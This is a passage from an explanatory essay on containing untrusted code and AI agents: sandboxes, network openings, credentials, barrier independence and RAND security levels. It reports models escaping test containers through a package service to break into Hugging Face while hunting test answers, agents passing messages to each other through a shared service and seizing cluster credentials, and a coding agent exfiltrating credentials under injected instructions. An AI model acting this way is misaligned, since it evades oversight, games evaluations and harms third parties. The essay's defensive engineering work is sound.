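Operators can avoid giving sandboxes direct internet access by putting a service in between. A package service, for instance, downloads software from public sites, keeps copies and passes them to the sandboxes. The service itself needs internet access, so a program that takes control of it may gain that access too. If a thousand sandboxes use the same package service, one flaw in it could give all of them internet access.

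OpenAI used this arrangement to test its models. It says each run had its own container, with a command line and other tools, and that it controlled the network separately. In its hacking tests, the containers had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they could use the network only to install packages through an internal service. In July 2026, models taking one of these tests reached the internet through that service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

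The models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so it was relying more than usual on containment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but reports no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face published this on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended.

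The incident is good evidence that openings matter, because escaping the container wasn't enough to get online. Two agents gained control of the virtual machine their container was running in. When one of them then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got through only by using the package service. A microVM around each run might have prevented the escape, but the agent could still have sent requests to the package service.

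OpenAI had already tried to make the service safer after finding on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. It took the service offline, removed a credential that many runs had shared, and limited the requests agents could send it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI had dealt with the flaws it knew about, but the service still had others.

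### How OpenAI redesigned its sandboxes

In its first response, OpenAI required all work in that research environment to run in microVMs from 20 July, and initially blocked all outbound traffic. It also cut off access to the package service, which it later removed.

The longer-term design lets some traffic through again. Code that OpenAI considers high-risk or untrusted must still run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Two independent sets of network controls restrict what the code can reach, one applied to the sandbox and the other to the whole cluster of machines that run the sandboxes.

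The second set is there in case the first fails. An agent that escaped its virtual machine and took over the host might be able to switch off any network rules the host enforced. But it would still have to get past the cluster's firewall, which the host shouldn't be able to change. OpenAI is adding controls to stop sandboxes and compromised services from altering their own network limits.

A second firewall doesn't help much if it has the same exception as the first. If OpenAI had kept the old package service and configured both firewalls to allow traffic to it, a request that exploited the service would have passed through both. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing every service that high-risk code can still reach.

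High-risk code is no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, although some jobs can use a service that supplies cached material. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research can use this service to fetch live pages. Live fetching is riskier because a program can send information out in the address it requests, while a stored copy can be supplied without contacting any outside server.

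The cache is a shared service and may have flaws too. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly, partly because small changes to a large system can open gaps that nobody notices. It is also adding alarms, including decoys designed to reveal an intruder.

OpenAI was still building parts of this system when it described them, so the design is unproven against a capable agent. The company accepted that its first emergency controls would slow research. Still, the plan addresses the route actually used to get out, which moving to virtual machines alone would not have done.

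### Credentials

An agent often has to log in to something, such as a code repository or a paid AI service. The simplest way is to put a password or access key in the sandbox, where every program can read it. A hostile program can then copy the credential to another computer and keep using it after the operator deletes the sandbox. In Azurescape, one credential with too many permissions put customers at risk even though each had a separate virtual machine.

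Training an agent to guard secrets does not reliably protect them. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions. Claude sent the employee's cloud login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 trials. The instructions came from the user, so little marked them as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have prevented the leak.

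It is safer to keep the key outside the sandbox. In Vercel's system, a program sends its request without a key, and a firewall on the host intercepts it. If the request is going to the right place and matches the customer's rules, the firewall adds the key and sends the request on. The program gets its answer without ever holding the key, so the key can't be stolen from inside the sandbox. The firewall has to decrypt requests to add keys, so it decrypts only traffic to sites the customer has chosen for this.

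The program can still misuse the access the key gives while it is running. If the key allows deleting a database, the program can send a request to delete it, and the firewall will add the key as usual. The customer therefore also needs to limit what the key can do, or have the firewall accept only certain kinds of request.

When a program needs to hold a credential itself, the operator can issue one with few permissions and a short lifetime. Cowork keeps the user's main credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without logging the user out. A token that expires in an hour is useless to somebody who finds it in a log a week later. The short lifetime gives much less protection against an AI agent, which may need only seconds to use the token.

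### Shared folders and the files an agent leaves behind

People share folders with an agent so that it can work on their files. However strong the sandbox is, this permission lets the agent read or damage anything in those folders. Cowork therefore gives the virtual machine access only to selected folders, and can make each one read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option protects against an agent deleting a folder's contents by mistake, but the agent may still be able to overwrite a file with rubbish, so the user also needs a backup.

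A link in an approved shared folder can look like an ordinary file but lead to a file elsewhere on the host. Anthropic advises developers to find out where a link goes before checking whether the agent may use it.

Closing one opening can make another less dangerous. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but allows it to write only in the project folder. It also blocks the network by default, so the agent can't directly send out a secret it reads. NVIDIA recommends also blocking reads outside the project folder, which would help if somebody later turned the network on.

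Restrictions like these can also replace supervision that has stopped working. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The sandbox cut requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions the sandbox made reasonably safe.

Files that an agent changes can cause harm after it has finished. A software project contains settings that determine what other programs run, such as the tool that checks the code. If an agent changes one of those settings, a code editor on the host may later run the agent's command with all the user's privileges. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security found seven flaws in four popular coding agents, and that most of the flaws let an agent affect the host through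 files or programs that the host trusted. A one-way network link wouldn't prevent this, because the dangerous file travels in the permitted direction.

The remedy is to treat the agent's files as if a stranger had sent them. The user can read the changes before accepting them, and build and test the program in another sandbox. NVIDIA also recommends blocking writes to settings files wherever they are, and running the whole code editor, along with everything it starts, in a sandbox. Sandboxing the editor is safer than sandboxing only the agent's commands, but it may be inconvenient for someone who uses the same editor for several projects.

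Operators can also throw the sandbox away after each job. METR gives every attempt at a task new containers and a new disk, and destroys them afterwards, so a program can't leave a trap on the disk for the next attempt. But destroying the sandbox doesn't affect files that somebody has already taken out, or notes that an agent saves for its next session. Anthropic expects attackers to hide instructions in such notes, because the agent rereads them every time it starts.

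Shared services can undo this protection too, because a fresh container doesn't erase what an earlier one stored elsewhere. OpenAI gave each run its own container, but the package service stayed in place between runs, and agents used it to leave messages for one another, making it what Lampson would have called a storage channel.

### Tools, host and network as separate questions

AISI built this distinction between a barrier and its openings into the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which it published in August 2025 as an addition to Inspect, its free framework for testing AI models. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes guidance that classifies isolation in three ways. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code, host isolation covers how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and network isolation covers which other systems the model can contact.

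The answers can differ a lot from one test to another. Here is how somebody might answer for three imaginary tests:

| Test | Tools | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions | None | No sandbox needed, because the model runs no code | None |
| Researching a subject online | Web search and a page reader | A container for the page reader | Approved sites |
| Attacking a practice network | A full command line | A virtual machine | Only the practice machines |

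A single scale from weak to strong would hide these differences. The web researcher needs more internet access than the hacker, but the host needs much less protection from it. A tester who asked only for "high security" might put the researcher in an expensive virtual machine and still leave its network connection open.

The toolkit provides three plugins for building sandboxes. One uses Docker for simpler tests, another uses Kubernetes for larger ones, and the third uses Proxmox, a system for managing virtual machines, for high-risk tests. In each case, Inspect runs outside the sandbox. It sends the model's commands into the sandbox and collects the results, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model or an API key for it.

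That arrangement removes two openings but leaves a third, because Inspect still has to read the agent's output. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use that output to attack Inspect's own code, and says it is working on defences. The same problem arises when a code editor reads an agent's files, but here the trusted program at risk is the one running the test.

The three questions also overlap. METR counts a web search tool as network access if it runs on a provider's servers. METR's rules for graphics processors also let an operator trade one kind of isolation for another. None of METR's stronger sandboxes supports them, so a test that needs a graphics processor has to use an ordinary container. If the test also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating for the weaker isolation by removing internet access, watching the test more closely or having a person approve the agent's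 actions. Alternatively, the tester can use dedicated machines.

AISI has since published a broader guide to its testing systems, which likewise recommends matching containment to the risk of the work.

### When the barrier fails

The main objection to the claim that openings matter most is that the controls on them may depend on the barrier. Vercel's firewall and the software that adds credentials to requests both run on the host. Code inside the microVM can't tamper with either, but code that escapes to the host might switch off the firewall and read the keys. If the same host serves other customers, their keys could be at risk too. Vercel (2026) accepts this and says isolation holds only if both the microVM and the network controls hold.

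Moving credentials out of the sandbox therefore protects them from a program that stays inside, but makes an escape more valuable to an attacker. A leak of host memory like PwnEscape could be enough to expose them, because a host that adds keys to its customers' requests must have those keys in memory at some point.

Putting controls inside the sandbox exposes them to the agent. Anthropic put Cowork's filter for requests to Anthropic's servers inside the virtual machine, because only the virtual machine could distinguish its own requests from an attacker's. An agent that took over the guest kernel could presumably bypass that filter without attacking the host.

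OpenAI's incident also supports this reply. On 19 July, agents broke out of a container running part of the package service and took control of its host machine. The host had access to other systems, and the agents went on to gain administrator control of a cluster and obtain credentials for several of OpenAI's cloud services. The limits on the original sandboxes no longer applied to agents using the host's access.

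Anthropic reports that the standard barriers in its products, including gVisor and virtual machines, have been dependable, and that the parts that failed were the ones it built itself. This shows that openings become the main concern once an operator has a strong barrier, but it doesn't show that a plain container would have held up equally well in the same products.

Operators can rely less on the barrier if they also limit the host's access. A host that runs untrusted code doesn't need a login for the company's payroll system, and a firewall on another machine can restrict the host's traffic. OpenAI now aims to leave few or no routes out, even for an attacker who has taken over a whole cluster. An agent that escaped on to such a host could still interfere with the other sandboxes there, which is a good reason not to run anything valuable on the same host.

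## Which barrier suits which threat

Keeping valuable things away from untrusted code is also a good rule for choosing a barrier. One attack can compromise everything that shares a kernel, so owners shouldn't put more on one kernel than they could bear to lose at once. Losing a company blog is much easier to bear than losing state secrets, and people who argue about containers often have such different examples in mind.

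To apply the rule, the owner needs a threat model and a limit on the loss they will accept. They can then look for the weakest barrier that keeps the loss within that limit, since stronger ones are usually slower or less convenient. They also have to decide which openings in the barrier the work needs.

### A company's own services

Suppose an online shop runs its catalogue, search and payment programs on Kubernetes. Its staff wrote the programs, so the likely attacker is an outsider who first has to find a flaw in one of them. The shop could survive losing the catalogue, which is public, but not the theft of its customers' card details.

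An online shop can run its catalogue and search programs in hardened containers that share a kernel, because an attacker who escapes from one gains little by reaching the other. The payment program belongs on a different virtual machine or server. The shop can then use containers everywhere without relying on one to protect anything critical.

The catalogue needs to respond to customers' requests and query its own database, but it doesn't need access to the rest of the internet or a login for the payment system.

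Microsoft calls a shared system hostile if even one workload on it can't be trusted. By that definition, a single hacked program would make the shop's cluster hostile. The shop can't rule out a hack, but it can decide beforehand which other programs would be running alongside the hacked one.

### A coding agent that may read hostile text

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes that once an agent obeys a hidden instruction, the attacker fully controls it. The developer could lose source code, login details and the other files on the computer. They can usually accept damage to the agent's copy of the project, and perhaps a leak of that one project's code.

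The weakest suitable barrier is a user-space kernel or a microVM, created for one session and then destroyed. A hardened container would also be enough on a spare computer that holds nothing else, because an attacker who escaped it would gain very little.

The same paper uses a rule from the programmer Simon Willison and the company Meta to choose the openings. Serious harm typically requires an agent to have three things in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to secrets or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. Removing any one limits the damage. A coding agent can hardly avoid untrusted text, so the developer has to restrict one of the other two. An agent working on public code with no passwords has little to leak and can have fairly wide internet access. An agent working on confidential code should be able to reach only the AI model's server and a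 store of approved packages.

The paper also suggests splitting the work between two agents. One reads the untrusted text but can't access the internet or change anything. It passes a summary to the other, which can act but never sees the original text. An attacker could still get the first agent to write a misleading summary.

A stronger barrier wouldn't remove all the risk. Data would still leave through the connection to the model's server, since everything the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model. The agent may also propose a subtly harmful change to the code, which only a careful reviewer would catch.

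The paper predicts that the most common kind of harm will involve no attacker. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program when the fault is in a database elsewhere. A cap on the number of changes the agent can make would help more than a better sandbox. The paper gives no measurements to support its prediction, but it is plausible, since mistakes don't require anyone to target the company.

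### Strangers' code on a shared cloud

A cloud provider has to assume that some customers signed up to attack the others. These attackers may have full control of their guest kernels and months to look for a way out. The provider can accept a customer wrecking their own virtual machine, but not one customer reading another's data.

Each customer therefore needs at least a separate virtual machine or microVM. Microsoft says that measures such as AppArmor reduce the chance of an exploit but don't guarantee protection. The provider also has to give each machine credentials that work only for that customer, or it risks another Azurescape.

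The openings are unusual here because many customers pay for unrestricted internet access. The provider should still block access to its own management systems, and a customer who wants to use the machine as a sandbox has to restrict its outbound traffic.

### A dangerous-capability test

AI companies test how much harm a new model could do, for instance by having it attack a practice network. The model is the potential attacker, and the testers don't yet know how skilled it is.

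Testers may also have turned off some of the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. A test of raw ability may have to omit those instructions and software, so the model needs a stronger barrier during the test than in ordinary use.

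The testers can accept losing the practice machines, but nothing else. Each run needs at least its own virtual machine, on hardware that does no other work, with a firewall on separate equipment. The model should be able to reach only the practice machines, and the testers need a channel for sending commands and collecting results. They should load any software beforehand, since OpenAI's package service turned out to be a way onto the internet. If they expect a model to find new flaws in hypervisors, they should physically disconnect the practice network from the internet.

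Monitoring can limit the damage if the barrier fails. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company wasn't using such monitoring during those tests. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This kind of monitoring works only if the model writes down enough of its plans.

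### State secrets and the most valuable models

The strongest attackers are interested in state secrets and in the weights of the best AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without its maker's restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels of security. The first two are for amateurs and opportunists. The other three are for more serious attackers:

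| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Where the weights are kept | Limit on data leaving | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | On machines that run nothing less secure | Under 1% of the weights' size per year, in one of three options for access | 2 |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | In a physically separate system with a few controlled connections | About 5% per year across all connections, enforced by hardware | 4 |
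| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, or in special tamper-proof devices | 50 GB per month from the isolated network | 8 |

At RAND's level 3, an isolated network is one of three ways staff may work with the weights, and level 4 still allows network connections. Only level 5 requires complete isolation. Even there, RAND allows the alternative of a device that can run the model but can't output its weights, because a model that serves the public has to be connected to something. RAND didn't know of anyone who had built such a device, and it considered level 5 unattainable at the time.

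From level 3 upwards, RAND doesn't allow the weights on the same computer as a less secure program, however good the container or virtual machine between them. It doesn't require an air gap until a much higher level.

The limits on outgoing data rely on the weights being very large. At 50 GB per month, copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. But thieves might compress the weights or take only the most useful part, so RAND advises assuming that they need at most a tenth of the full size, which would take two months to copy. The limit isn't enough by itself, and RAND also requires several people to approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

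A task force founded in March 2025 has been trying to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the task force's first draft of the requirements and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft goes further than RAND did. It puts an air gap around the whole network used to develop the most valuable models and run them internally. The weights stay in separate enclaves within that network, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks. AI models run research experiments in sandboxes outside the enclaves, so a model that escaped its sandbox would still face another barrier to reaching the weights.

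The air-gapped network can cover offices and data centres in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether those links could withstand attacks by a state. They also leave defences designed specifically for misaligned models to a later version. Level 5 is still some way off, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it.

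Limits on outgoing data do little to protect state secrets, because a damaging document may be only a few kilobytes long. Some research ideas are just as small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a method for building better AI. Secrets this small need an air gap and strict control over the people who can cross it.

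RAND's levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore more useful for deciding what to build next than for predicting which attackers will fail to get in.

### The five cases compared

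| Case | Attacker | What needs protecting | Tolerable loss | Weakest barrier that fits | Openings allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own services | Outsider who hacks one program | Customer data and other services | One low-value group of services | Hardened containers, with a separate kernel for each level of value | Customers' requests and named databases |
| Coding agent | Author of text the agent reads | Code, credentials and the user's computer | The agent's copy of one project | User-space kernel or microVM for each session | Model's server, approved packages, changes sent for review |
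| Strangers' code on a shared cloud | Another customer | Other customers' data and the host | The attacker's own virtual machine | Virtual machine or microVM for each customer | Internet if the customer wants it, but no management systems |
| Dangerous-capability test | The model being tested | Everything outside the test | The practice machines | Virtual machine on dedicated hardware, with a separate firewall | Practice machines and the testers' channel |
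| State secrets or the most valuable weights | A capable state, or an insider | The secrets or weights | Almost none | Air gap, with guarded premises | Reviewed transfers, with a hardware limit on any permanent link |

### A test for a proper sandbox

A sandbox without an air gap can still be a proper one, in the sense that it is reasonable to run hostile code in it. It should meet these conditions:

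1. The people running it have written down the threat model.
2. The untrusted code doesn't share a kernel with anything valuable.
3. The sandbox refuses egress by default and allows only named exceptions.
4. It contains no lasting credentials.
5. The operator installs security fixes promptly, on the host as well as in the guest.
6. There is a second barrier that doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

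A written threat model is useful partly because people can check whether they agree with it. In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, it had told the models that they had no internet access, although they did. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a source who said that the sandboxes were online to make the tests realistic, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic calls the connection a misconfiguration. Either way, a shared list of permitted connections would probably have exposed the misunderstanding before the first run.

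The operator also has to check that the sandbox matches the document. The earliest of those incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it only when reviewing its records in July. At level 4, RAND recommends that the protected system run a program that keeps trying to contact the internet, so that the security team learns of any opening. Such a program would be easy to add to an ordinary sandbox too.

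Whether a container meets the condition about kernels depends on what else shares its kernel. A plain container meets it when running alone in a virtual machine that holds nothing of value, but even a carefully hardened one fails if a password store is on the same kernel.

RAND's level 3 allows seven days to install critical updates on production systems. That may be too slow for a sandbox that runs strangers' code, since McCune's AI model turned a published flaw into an escape within hours. An operator who can't patch that fast can pause the riskiest work until the fix is in place.

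Some useful products don't pass the test, including Nagashima's virtual machine for coding agents, which leaves internet access on. The test is for people who expect the code to attack them.

### Why two layers can amount to one

The requirement for a second barrier is the easiest to get wrong, because two layers can look independent when they aren't. Suppose a container has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and a virtual machine has a 1% chance. These numbers are only illustrative. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen is

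*0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%*

Now add a 0.5% chance that somebody finds one flaw that defeats both. The total becomes

*0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0055, or about 0.55%*

The combined risk is now eleven times as high, and the shared flaw accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Making the container twice as reliable would reduce the total only to about 0.52%, while halving the chance of a shared flaw would reduce it to about 0.30%. A third layer with the same flaw would leave the total at about 0.5%, however strong it was otherwise.

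Shared flaws are a concern on Linux because KVM runs inside the host's kernel, which also enforces the restrictions of Firecracker's jailer. A guest that uses a flaw in KVM to take control of that kernel therefore defeats both Firecracker and its jailer. Januscape was a flaw of this kind. PwnEscape also bypassed the jailer, but through the kernel's networking code.

Putting a container inside the virtual machine makes the two barriers more independent, because the guest's kernel enforces the container's restrictions. Januscape needed root access in the guest, so an attacker confined to an unprivileged container would have had to break out of it first. But both kernels are usually Linux, and the same people often update them. If updates fall a month behind, both kernels may have a known hole. The barriers are also less independent against a skilled attacker, since somebody who can break a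 hypervisor can probably break a container too.

RAND's definition of an independent layer requires that it be expected to hold even if all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. By that definition, the jailer wouldn't count as a second layer against a flaw in KVM.

A firewall on separate equipment would be a better second barrier, because it doesn't depend on the host's kernel. Using different products can also help. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that a fault in one device doesn't expose the data. But they also repeat NIST's warning that a mixture of technologies is more complex to manage, which can lead to mistakes. A small team that knows only Linux may be safer adding a simple external firewall than running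 a second hypervisor it doesn't understand.
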